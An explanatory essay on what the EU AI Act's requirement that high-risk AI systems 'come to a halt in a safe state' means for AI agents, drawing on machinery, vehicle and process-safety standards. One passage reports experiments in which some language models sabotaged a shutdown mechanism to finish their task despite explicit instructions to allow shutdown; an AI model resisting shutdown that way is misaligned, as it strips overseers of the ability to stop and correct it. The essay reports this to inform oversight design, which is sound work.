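# The EU AI Act's "halt in a safe state" requirement and AI agents

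## What does the Act require, of whom, and from when?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by their risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans a few practices, places few or no duties on most systems, and reserves its heaviest duties for what it calls high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, anyone who develops a high-risk system for the EU market must design it so that people can oversee it while it runs, which includes being able to stop it.

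The stopping rule, Article 14(4)(e), requires that the people in charge of overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that allows it to "come to a halt in a safe state". This wording is from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

The Act does not define "safe state", a term engineers use for a condition of equipment in which the risk is acceptable. It is unclear what the term means for software that has already sent emails and changed records in other companies' systems, and whether sellers of such software can comply depends on that meaning.

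The "or" in the clause is a weak basis for offering some other means of intervening and leaving out the stop button. The clause describes what a person must be able to do, and someone who is able to do either of two things has both available. A developer would have a stronger basis in the opening words of Article 14(4), under which overseers receive these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14(3) adds that oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A developer could argue that a stop button is disproportionate for a simple system, but the same provisions require more oversight for a highly autonomous one.

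### Agents, and the people who answer for them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting through tools, with little human involvement in each step. A large language model usually does the planning. It breaks the goal into sub-tasks and issues tool calls, which are requests to other programs or services to do something, such as send an email or change a record. The other program carries out the request and returns a result, which the model uses to choose its next step. Tool calls let the agent change things outside itself, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats them as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

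One of their examples is a recruitment agent that screens CVs against a job's requirements, ranks the candidates, books interviews through a calendar service and drafts the rejection emails. It works inside systems that its maker may well not own, such as the employer's applicant database and mail server. If someone stops it partway through, it may have ranked only half the candidates and already put a few interviews in other people's calendars.

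The Act assigns duties by role and defines the roles in Article 3, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reprints in *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026). The provider is the firm that develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. A software company that sells the recruitment agent to a retailer is the provider, and the retailer is the deployer. The overseer is the natural person whom the deployer assigns to human oversight. Under Article 26(2), the deployer must choose someone with the necessary competence, training and authority.

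The developer of the underlying model may be yet another company. As Nannini and colleagues point out, when an agent is built on someone else's general-purpose model, the Act has separate rules for the model and the system. Article 14 is one of the rules for systems, so it binds the firm that sells the recruitment agent, even if that firm rents the model from a much larger company.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which include Article 14. Under Article 43(2), the provider of a recruitment agent does this assessment itself, without an outside body. So the provider will normally be the first to decide what a safe state is for its agent, and a regulator may not look at that decision until the agent is already in use.

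### When an agent is high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents. In its AI Act Service Desk Q&A, the European Commission considers the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model sufficient to cover them, so the rules for both apply. It adds that its regulatory thinking on agents is "only preliminary at this stage". An agent therefore becomes high-risk through Article 6, like any other AI system.

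Article 6(1) covers an AI system that is a product, or a safety component of one, if the product falls under an EU product law listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts, and must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. Article 6(2) covers systems meant for a use listed in Annex III. These uses fall into eight areas, including critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement.

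Few office agents will qualify as high-risk through Annex I, and recent amendments have made it less likely. In July 2026 the EU adopted the "Digital Omnibus on AI", *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. Under the new Article 6(1a), a system that serves solely for user assistance, automation or convenience, with no bearing on safety, is not a safety component. Under Article 6(1b), any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as one.

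Under the omnibus, Article 14 also no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other Annex I products, the Commission may limit the application of Article 14 where sectoral law already gives equivalent protection.

The recruitment agent falls under Annex III. Nannini and colleagues place it under point 4(a), which covers recruitment and selection. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and an agent that ranks candidates by their CVs almost certainly profiles them.

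By contrast, consider a personal email assistant that reads one person's inbox, drafts replies and files newsletters. Handling one's own mail is in none of the eight areas of Annex III, so the assistant is not normally high-risk and Article 14 does not apply to its provider. If the user is a private individual acting for personal purposes, Article 2(10) also exempts them from the duties of a deployer. The assistant can still delete a mailbox or write to the wrong person as easily as the recruitment agent can.

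*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reaches the same general conclusion, that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. It opens with an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, choosing the stock and setting the prices. In a later version hosted by the *Wall Street Journal*, the agent lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Running a small shop is not an Annex III use either. Classification depends on the area of use, so an agent can be very autonomous and lose money without coming under Article 14.

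An agent's classification can also change with its use. In the mapping by Nannini and colleagues, a customer-service agent that answers queries and pays refunds is subject to transparency duties under the Act, and becomes high-risk if a firm integrates it into credit or insurance decisions. An accounting agent becomes high-risk if it also judges creditworthiness.

### Agents with no fixed purpose

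Classifying an agent requires identifying its intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Many firms market their agents as assistants for almost anything a person can do at a computer, so the intended purpose may be hard to identify. The same agent might file newsletters and sort job applications.

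The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) cover systems that providers present as broadly applicable. If the provider does not consistently limit the system's use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk. This applies particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Ruling out recruitment in the terms of service, for example, will not help a provider whose examples and marketing encourage it.

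Without this rule, a provider could avoid Article 14 by not saying what its product is for, and providers of the most versatile agents would have the lightest duties.

There is a decent legal objection, however. Intended purpose is supposed to be what the provider intends, and a provider's silence about recruitment is weak evidence that it wants to serve recruiters. The Act also has a separate concept, reasonably foreseeable misuse, for uses outside the intended purpose. If a use falls within the intended purpose just because it is foreseeable, it becomes unclear which uses that concept would still cover. The Commission could reply that it also considers how the provider presents the product, and that "use it for anything" is itself a statement of purpose. That reply seems stronger for a product advertised as suitable for almost anything than for one whose documentation merely doesn't mention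 recruitment.

The guidelines will not settle the matter, because they are non-binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They are also a draft. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, a targeted consultation ran until 23 July 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

If the draft approach is kept, the provider of a general-purpose agent can either exclude the high-risk uses, clearly and in all its materials, or build the agent to meet Article 14 in every one of them. Meeting the stop clause would be especially hard. Halting an agent halfway through a batch of job applications causes different problems from halting it halfway through marking exams, so the provider would have to work out a safe state for uses it never specifically designed for. Excluding those uses shifts some of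 the burden to customers, since one that then uses the agent for recruitment may itself become the provider under Article 25.

Splitting the work among several agents probably doesn't avoid the high-risk classification. The law firm Arthur Cox reads the draft guidelines as covering interconnected and agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. On this reading, an agent that reads CVs, another that scores them and a third that books interviews would be treated together, however modest each task is alone. At the start of the year, Nannini and colleagues could find no guidance specific to agents from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps supervise the Act. The draft now provides some, but it deals only with classification. The Commission promises further guidelines on how to meet the requirements, where one would expect an explanation of "safe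 state".

### Who may stop what

The provider makes it possible to stop the system. Under Article 14(3)(a), it builds oversight measures into the system before sale, "when technically feasible". Under Article 14(3)(b), it identifies measures that the deployer can appropriately put in place. It may use either kind or both. The maker of the recruitment agent could build in a control that ends the agent's run, and could also tell the retailer how to withdraw the agent's access to the retailer's mail server, which only the retailer can do.

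The technical feasibility condition applies only to the built-in measures. A provider that cannot build part of the stop into its product may be able to leave that part to the deployer. Article 14(4) still requires the provider to supply the system so that the overseer can halt it, as appropriate and proportionate.

The overseer is the person who interrupts the system. Article 14 gives the aim of oversight, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including under reasonably foreseeable misuse, but it does not list the occasions for interrupting the system. The overseer must also be able to decide not to use the system in a given situation, and to disregard, override or reverse its output.

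Article 26(5) gives the deployer a duty to stop using the system, separate from the ability to stop it. The duty applies when the deployer has reason to consider that using the system according to its instructions may present a risk as defined in Article 79(1), broadly a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on the market.

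Stopping use of the system is a bigger step than pressing the stop button. An overseer who sees the recruitment agent booking an interview with the wrong candidate can halt that run, fix the mistake and start again. But a retailer that has reason to think the agent systematically marks down older applicants has to stop using it.

Article 14(4)(e) provides the stop button for the people the deployer has assigned to oversee the system. It gives regulators no right to press it, even if they learn that an agent is doing damage. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law allocates the power to halt running systems, uses the clause as an example of a requirement that leaves the hard questions unanswered, including who may stop the system, when they may do so, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

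Authorities can order a withdrawal, which keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, or a recall, which takes a system back from deployers or disables its use. A recall could in effect switch off every copy of an agent, but it works through a legal order to a company.

The authority that gives the order depends on who made the agent. Under the amended Article 75, in the Official Journal of the European Union, the AI Office has exclusive competence over systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. A recruitment agent from a large model developer would therefore come under the AI Office, while one from a small firm that rents its model would normally come under a national authority. The AI Office must notify the national authority for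 the market concerned before it restricts, withdraws or recalls a system. It must also send the company its preliminary findings before it formally finds non-compliance. This procedure is reasonable for a defective product but not much use for stopping an agent that is halfway through a task.

An order of this kind can also affect people it doesn't target. According to Perez, the US government directed Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments from several jurisdictions and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. None of the seven has a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. Article 14 doesn't cover restarting either, so a provider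 must decide for itself who may restart a halted agent and after what checks.

### The dates

The rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III and from 2 August 2027 to those that are high-risk under Annex I. The omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to recital 40 of the text in the Official Journal of the European Union.

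The omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms the Annex III date, and *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports both dates from the new Article 113. Some sources still give older dates, including the European Commission's Service Desk answers, which predate the change.

The postponement was largely due to late technical standards. The Commission first proposed that the high-risk rules apply once it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, or on a fixed date at the latest. The adopted law sets fixed dates without that condition. Recital 40 urges the Commission to have its support measures ready in time, but Article 14 will apply to recruitment agents from 2 December 2027 even if no one has explained by then what a safe state is.

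Some agents will have longer to comply because Article 111(2) contains a grace period for systems already on the market before a cut-off date. According to recital 39 in the Official Journal of the European Union, a provider that has lawfully placed a single unit on the market before that date may keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design remains unchanged. A significant design change ends the exemption.

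That condition will be hard for agents to meet, because their providers tend to replace the underlying model and add tools over time. A new model in a recruitment agent would plausibly count as a significant change, though the recital does not address this case. For systems intended for use by public authorities, the grace period ends on 2 August 2030 even if they have not changed.

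## Where does the stop requirement come from, and what is a safe state for a machine?

The stop button first appeared in EU policy on AI as a question on a checklist. In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), to write ethics guidelines. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines* of December 2018 end with questions for people who build or use AI systems, including whether there is a "stop button" for systems that learn by themselves or make decisions autonomously.

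Elsewhere the draft recommends a mechanism for "fail-safe shutdown", an engineering term for a shutdown that leaves equipment harmless even when something has broken. It also recommends a way to resume operation after a forced shutdown, for example after an attack. The experts treated the button as a matter of human control and the fail-safe shutdown as a matter of security.

The final version of *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* came out in April 2019, after more than 500 comments on the draft. The European Commission's page on the guidelines lists human agency and oversight among their seven requirements. Their checklist covers whether a system has a stop button or procedure to abort an operation safely where needed, and whether using it aborts the whole process, aborts part of it or hands control to a person. The guidelines were voluntary, so a developer could proceed without a way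 to stop the system safely.

### How "safe state" got into the Act

The European Commission proposes EU laws. The Council, which represents the national governments, and the European Parliament each settle a position, and the three then negotiate the final text in meetings called trilogues. The Commission adopted its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021, the Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022, and Parliament voted on 14 June 2023. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note written to prepare for the negotiations, gives these dates.

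The Commission's proposal required the overseer to be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". It did not mention a safe state, and it dropped the word "safely", which had appeared in the 2019 checklist.

The 2022 draft position of the Council of the European Union left the stop requirement almost unchanged and added no safe-state wording. It did soften the opening words of Article 14(4). The Commission had proposed giving overseers their abilities "as appropriate to the circumstances", and the Council changed "appropriate" to "appropriate and proportionate". Parliament later chose the same words, and the Act keeps them but drops "to the circumstances".

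The European Parliament introduced the safe state in Amendment 319, which it published beside the Commission's wording. Under the amendment, the button or procedure has to allow the system "to come to a halt in a safe state". This requirement would not apply if human interference "increases the risks" or would harm the system's performance, in view of the generally acknowledged state of the art.

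The exception for risk is easy to defend. If an AI system is balancing the pressure in a gas network, an untrained person who interrupts it may cause the accident that the button is supposed to prevent. The exception for performance is much harder to defend, because stopping a system nearly always harms its performance, and a provider could have argued on that basis that the clause didn't apply. Parliament may have meant something narrower, such as a person overruling a medical system that is more accurate than they are, but the amendment isn't limited to such cases.

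Article 14(4)(e) of the final Act keeps the safe state and drops the whole exception. Trilogues take place behind closed doors, and the published versions of the clause include no reason for the change. The negotiators may have rejected the idea that some systems should have no stop, or they may have found the exception unnecessary because a stop that makes things more dangerous doesn't reach a safe state anyway. These explanations support different readings of the clause when it applies to software.

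The final Act also left out Parliament's proposed requirement, in Amendment 314, that oversight allow "thorough investigation after an incident". Article 14(1) requires only that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. So Article 14 does not expressly require a stop to leave the system in a condition that someone can investigate, although the Act has separate rules on keeping logs.

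Parliament proposed a definition of "state of the art", a term its exception relied on, but not of "safe state", most likely because the phrase was already routine in engineering and seemed to need no explanation. For decades, EU law had regulated how machines stop, and a new Machinery Regulation is dated 14 June 2023, the day Parliament voted on the AI Act.

### How machinery law treats stopping

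The Machinery Directive (2006/42/EC) covers most machinery sold in the EU. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 is due to replace it on 20 January 2027 and largely keeps its stopping rules. Both distinguish between normal, operational and emergency stops.

For a normal stop, every machine needs a control that brings it safely to a complete stop, and each workstation needs a control that stops some or all of the machine's functions, depending on the hazards there. A stop command takes priority over a start command. Once the dangerous parts have stopped, the machine must cut the energy supply to their actuators, the components that turn energy into movement, such as motors and hydraulic cylinders. A stopped machine that still has power could start again by accident.

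An operational stop leaves the power on. Manufacturers may provide one where the work requires it, for instance when a machine has to hold its exact position between two steps. The machine must then monitor and maintain the standstill.

The emergency stop, the red button, is there to avert a danger that is present or about to arise. It must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks" and, where necessary, trigger protective movements. For example, if a worker's hand is caught between two rollers, stopping the rollers leaves the hand trapped, so the emergency stop may also need to move them apart. The button stays engaged after someone presses it. Releasing it must not restart the machine, only make a restart possible.

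A machine needs no emergency stop device if the device would not reduce the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not allow the special measures that the danger requires. Hand-held tools are also exempt. The risk exception resembles the one Parliament proposed for AI but is narrower, because a machine without an emergency stop still needs a normal stop, whereas Parliament's amendment would have removed the only stop in the clause.

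When machines work together, the rules require the stop controls to also stop related equipment whose continued operation may be dangerous. For example, if a robot stacks boxes that arrive on a conveyor, stopping only the robot lets the boxes pile up and fall.

The details are in technical standards. ISO 13850 covers the emergency stop function, and its European version is a harmonised standard, so a manufacturer who follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Under ISO 13850, a single human action must be enough to trigger the stop, and the stop must override every other function of the machine. The designer must also decide which section of machinery each button stops, called its "span of control", and make that section clear to the people who might press the button.

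Under ISO 13850, the emergency stop is a backup. Guards and other protective measures should already keep people away from moving parts, and a manufacturer can't leave them out just because the machine has an emergency stop.

### AI in machinery after the omnibus

The new Machinery Regulation already has some rules for machines that learn. The control system of a machine with self-evolving behaviour must not make it act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. A human supervisor must be able to stop autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless tractor, from a distance. Apart from stopping the machine, the supervisor's remote controls may only start it or move it to a safe position and condition.

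The 2026 omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, so Article 14 no longer applies to it directly. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to Section B products, and most requirements come from the product law. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an explainer from a French occupational risk organisation, describes the effect as excluding the Act's technical obligations.

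The Commission must now write the matching requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which contains the stopping rules. According to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, these requirements must cover high-risk AI that is a safety component of a machine or is itself a machine. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers may rely on the standards made for the AI Act.

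The omnibus doesn't say how closely the new rules must follow Article 14. The Commission could copy the stop clause into Annex III, or decide that the existing stopping rules already cover most of what is needed. In either case, a machine builder will read "safe state" alongside several detailed rules on stopping that have no equivalent for the provider of a recruitment agent.

### Three ways to stop a motor

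IEC 60204-1, the main standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories according to what happens to the power.

In a category 0 stop, the machine immediately cuts power to its actuators. This suits a small parcel conveyor, where friction halts the belt within a short distance. The standard calls a category 0 stop uncontrolled because the motor does not control how the machine slows down, though a mechanical brake may help.

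In a category 1 stop, the actuators keep their power until the machine has come to rest, and then lose it. If an industrial robot arm carrying a car door at full speed suddenly loses power, the brakes clamp and the arm may swing off course or drop the door. So the controller slows the arm along its planned path and cuts the power once the arm is still.

In a category 2 stop, the machine comes to a controlled halt and the power stays on. A milling machine may use one when the operator wants to measure the workpiece, while the motor holds the heavy cutting head in place above it. A category 2 stop corresponds to the operational stop in the Machinery Directive.

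The designer picks a stop category for each function after assessing the risks, and one machine may use all three. The categories do not rank stops by safety, but an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. This is because in category 2 a person near the machine depends on the control system to keep it still, and a fault in that system may be why someone pressed the button.

Category 1 has a milder form of the same problem, because the controller has to work properly for another second or so while the machine slows down. Designers often add a timer that cuts the power after a fixed period even if the machine is still moving, accepting a rough stop if the smooth one fails.

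Software engineers have rough counterparts to these categories, from killing a program outright to pausing it with its connections open.

### What engineers mean by a safe state

The general definition of a safe state comes from IEC 61508, the basic international standard for safety functions that rely on electronics or software. It defines a safe state as the state of the equipment under control when safety is achieved, and safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. So a safe state can still involve some risk, and someone has to judge how much is acceptable.

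The standard also distinguishes the equipment from the electronics that control it, and the safe state is a state of the equipment. If the computer that runs a furnace crashes, the furnace may be overheating, so confirming that the computer has stopped issuing commands doesn't show that the furnace is in a safe state.

Two notes make the definition more flexible. Equipment may have to pass through several intermediate safe states before it reaches the final one. In some situations, a safe state exists only while the equipment is continuously controlled, and that control may be needed indefinitely.

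ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, defines a safe state as an operating mode that, in case of a failure, has no unreasonable level of risk. For example, if an airbag's control unit detects a fault in itself, it can switch the airbag off and turn on a warning light. Having no airbag is worse than having a working one, but much better than having one that might go off on the motorway. This state is safe relative to a particular hazard, the airbag firing when it shouldn't.

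Under ISO 26262, engineers also work out how long a fault can last before it leads to a hazardous event, and the system has to react within that time. If it can't reach the safe state fast enough, they must specify an "emergency operation", a temporary mode that keeps people safe until it does.

Neither definition requires the equipment to halt, but the AI Act requires both a halt and a safe state. A conveyor or a saw can meet both requirements because it is safe when it stands still, but some machines are not safe when halted.

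### When stopping at once is dangerous

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez distinguishes systems by what it takes to stop them. An escalator needs a button that anyone can press. A process plant needs a sequence of steps, a railway needs coordination across a network, and control of AI agents is spread among many actors. Stopping even an escalator can hurt people, since riders may fall if someone presses the button for no reason.

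In a chemical plant, for example, the order of the shutdown steps matters. Suppose a reactor mixes two chemicals that give off heat as they react. To shut it down, the operators first stop feeding in chemicals. They keep the stirrer and the cooling water running until the remaining material has reacted and the temperature has dropped, and only then switch off the pumps. If they switched everything off at once, the reaction would continue without cooling. To prepare for a power cut, plant designers can fit the feed valve with a spring that closes it when the power fails, and the cooling valve with a spring that opens it.

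The accident at Seveso, in northern Italy, followed a badly managed stop. On Saturday 10 July 1976, workers at a chemical factory interrupted a batch before it was finished because the plant was closing for the weekend. They turned off the heating, then the stirrer, and left the mixture in the reactor. The mixture was still hot enough for a slow reaction to begin, and after several hours the pressure burst a safety disc and released a cloud containing dioxin over the surrounding towns. When the workers left, the plant would have looked safely shut down to almost anyone. The EU's directives on major chemical accidents are still known by the town's name.

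Whether an automated car can stop safely depends on where it is. Stopping suddenly in the fast lane of a motorway is very dangerous. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, therefore uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Some risk remains, as the word "minimal" implies. Depending on the fault and the traffic, the best available place to stop may be a lay-by, the hard shoulder or the car's own lane.

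UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, sets out how a car reaches a safe state. When the system can no longer handle the situation, it signals the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before beginning a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, in most cases braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. In a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

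This can go wrong if the car misjudges its surroundings. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. Its software then misread the crash as a side collision and began pulling over, as it would after a minor accident, dragging the woman about six metres. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in the road, but here the car should have stayed where it was.

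An aircraft in flight cannot halt. Until it lands, it is safe only while someone or something keeps flying it. IEC 61508 describes this kind of safe state as one that depends on continuous control. Airlines have to plan for this before take-off. A twin-engine airliner crossing an ocean must follow a route that keeps it within an approved flying time of a suitable airport, so that it can still reach one if an engine fails.

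Pilots can stop individual systems, but this doesn't undo what those systems have done. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused an automatic system on the Boeing 737 MAX, called MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The crew used the cut-out switches, which disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor and stopped MCAS. But the stabiliser stayed where MCAS had left it, and at that speed the air pressed on it so hard that the pilots could not move it back by hand. The flight data indicate that they switched the motor back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again.

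Those switches worked in the narrow sense that they stopped any further commands from the system from taking effect. The aircraft was still in danger because of the commands it had already carried out.

### What makes a machine's safe state definable

An engineer can usually describe the safe state of an ordinary factory machine in a sentence or two, because the hazards are known. Machinery law requires the manufacturer to assess the risks before selling the machine, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The hazards of a saw or a press include cutting, crushing, electric shock and flying fragments. They are fairly few and well understood, so the manufacturer can check a proposed stop against each one. This check would have failed at Seveso, because the slow reaction that caused the accident was not known at the time.

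It also helps that the danger is confined to a place. The Machinery Directive defines a danger zone as any zone within or around machinery in which a person is subject to a risk to their health or safety. The manufacturer can put a fence around the zone, or a light curtain, which stops the machine when someone breaks its beams. ISO 13855 gives the method for working out how far away the curtain has to be. In its basic form, the formula is

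S = K × T + C

where S is the minimum distance from the danger, K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the total time the machine needs to detect the person and stop, and C is an extra distance for how far someone can reach in before the curtain detects them. For a curtain that detects a body or an arm but not a hand, the usual values are K = 1,600 millimetres per second and C = 850 millimetres. If the machine takes half a second to stop, the curtain must stand at least 1,650 millimetres away.

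The calculation shows how much a bounded danger zone simplifies stopping safely. The machine only has to stop before a person can reach it, and the manufacturer can make up for a slow stop with a longer distance. A public road has no fence, so the Cruise car had to determine where the people were.

Finally, the manufacturer controls the actuators and the energy that drives them. It chooses the motors, brakes and valves, and knows what each one does when the power goes off. In many robots, for example, electricity holds the brakes open and springs clamp them shut when the power is cut, which keeps the arm from falling. Some energy can remain after the power is off, such as that stored in a cylinder of compressed air or a load hanging from a crane, and machinery law requires the manufacturer to provide a way to release it or make it harmless.

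This control can extend to equipment that other companies made. A firm that combines a robot, a conveyor and a packing machine from three suppliers into one production line normally counts as the manufacturer of the whole line. It must assess the risks of the combination and make sure a stop reaches every part that could be dangerous. The firm can do this because all the equipment is in one building, so it can run a cable from the emergency stop to each machine.

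## What can "halt in a safe state" mean for software?

The provider of a recruitment agent cannot hard-wire its stop control to the retailer's mail server, and no standard lists the hazards of a half-finished hiring round. So the provider has to work out what its stop must achieve from the wording of Article 14(4)(e). No court has interpreted that wording, no authority has enforced it, and the Commission has not yet published its promised guidelines.

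When the Court of Justice does get a case, it will look at the wording, the surrounding provisions and the purpose of the rules, as it does with all EU legislation. It will also consult the recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles, which help explain a provision but cannot override it.

### The words around "safe state"

Article 14(4) requires the provider to supply the system so that overseers are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do the things the article lists. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, point out that the law explains neither adjective. They expect little leeway in practice, because Article 14 applies only to systems that are already high-risk.

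For an agent, then, proportionality is more likely to affect what kind of stop the provider must offer than whether it must offer one. An agent that only ranks CVs may need only a button that ends the program, while one that also books interviews and writes to applicants needs something more elaborate.

The overseer must be able to "intervene" in the system's operation or "interrupt" it. Grammatically, the safe-state condition applies to the stop button or similar procedure, and so to interrupting. An overseer who rejects one email the agent proposes, but lets the agent continue, has intervened and doesn't have to bring anything to a safe state.

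*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) paraphrases the clause with the stop button as one example of how to interrupt a system. The Act's wording is slightly stricter. The drafters wrote "for example" before the tools and methods in point (c) of the same list, on interpreting the system's output, but not before the stop button in point (e), so a provider that uses something other than a button should be able to show that it is similar to one. The important feature of a button is presumably that one person can use it at once, without anyone's permission, whatever the machine is doing. Withdrawing the agent's passwords from an administrator's console would probably qualify, but sending a support request to the provider would not.

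Typing "stop" into the agent's chat window is a harder case, because a language model treats the word as one more piece of text to take into account. Under recital 73, as summarised in In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a high-risk system should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that it cannot override and that make it respond to human intervention. A typed request doesn't reliably meet that description. Perez cites experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues ran over 100,000 trials on thirteen models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish their task, even under explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. Those scenarios were artificial, and newer models have replaced the ones in the study. The provider can avoid the problem by having conventional software intercept the typed word and end the run,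 so that typing it works like pressing a stop button.

The procedure must be one that "allows" the system to come to a halt in a safe state. A natural explanation for this wording is that a safe halt can take a moment. A robot arm needs power while it slows down, and an agent may need to finish writing a record before it shuts down. A stop that gives the agent time to finish can comply without being instantaneous, but one that kills the program partway through the record may not. A provider might argue instead that "allows" is weaker than "ensures". That is true to the extent that no stop works every time, but it is a less natural explanation of the wording.

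"Halt" is easier to interpret than "safe state". A paused agent has halted if only a person can start it again, so an agent that restarts at midnight because nobody cancelled a scheduled job has not halted. The halt needs to cover only the deployer's own use. The retailer's overseer does not need to shut down the underlying model for the thousands of other firms that may rent it.

### Where "the system" ends

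An agent is a model and one or more ordinary programs that run it. The model only produces text, and a program turns that text into an email or a booking. Perez uses "system" for the whole assembly, which fits the Act because the provider sells it all under its own name. Stopping only the model would therefore not halt the system. Instructions the model has already issued may still take effect, and the program may retry a failed request.

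It is less clear whether the system also includes the tools the agent calls. Article 3(1), as reprinted by Osborne Clarke, defines an AI system as one whose outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments". A calendar the agent writes to seems to be part of that environment. Article 15(4) also separates the system from its environment, requiring resilience to errors in either, including errors that arise from interaction with "other systems". The conformity assessment covers what the provider places on the market, which for a recruitment agent does not include the retailer's mail server.

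A tool can still be part of the system. If the provider supplies the agent with its own database and scheduler, both are parts of the product. The connectors, small programs that translate the agent's requests into a form that a particular service accepts, are also parts of it. Helper agents should count too. Suppose the recruitment agent starts a second agent to check references, as its provider intended. If the overseer stops the first agent and the second keeps contacting former employers, the system hasn't halted in any useful sense. Arthur Cox's reading of the draft classification guidelines supports this view.

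The most workable boundary of the system is probably the point where the provider's product hands a request to a service that someone else runs. But this boundary determines only what has to halt, not what has to be safe. In the engineering definition, a furnace's safe state is a condition of the furnace, not of its computer. Article 14(2) likewise concerns risks to people, who are outside the system by definition. An applicant who has received a rejection meant for someone else is equally disadvantaged whether the provider or another company owns the mail server.

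So a provider can't show that its halted agent is in a safe state just by pointing out that the affected records are in another company's product. It may be able to show that it could do nothing about those records, but that is a different argument that depends on Articles 8 and 9.

### Three readings

Suppose the recruitment agent is working through 200 applications for a warehouse job and has permission to send its own emails. After 80 applications, the overseer notices that the agent is judging applicants by the requirements of a different job, and stops it. By then it has sent 30 rejections and booked six interviews. It has also just sent the calendar service a request to book a seventh, but hasn't received a response. The seventh booking is an action in flight, a tool call that the agent has issued but has no result for yet.

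The possible answers to what must be true before an agent is in a safe state fall roughly into three groups. The grouping and its labels are for convenience and do not come from the Act or its commentators.

- On the narrow reading, the system only has to issue no further actions. The agent sends no more emails, and nobody has to find out what happened to the seventh interview.
- On the middle reading, the system must also cancel or account for actions in flight, and the stop must create no new danger. The overseer can see whether the seventh booking went through, and the 120 unread applications don't show up in the retailer's records as rejected.
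- On the broad reading, the stop must do all of that and also reverse or compensate for harmful effects that the system has already produced. The applicants whom the agent wrongly rejected hear that their rejections no longer stand.

### How the readings fit the Act

The narrow reading is easy to test and often good enough, since a program that isn't running usually does no harm. Recital 73 also gives it some support. In the passage Perez quotes, the overseer should be able to "stop the system if it does not perform as intended", with no mention of a safe state. The recital connects avoiding negative consequences with intervening, not with stopping.

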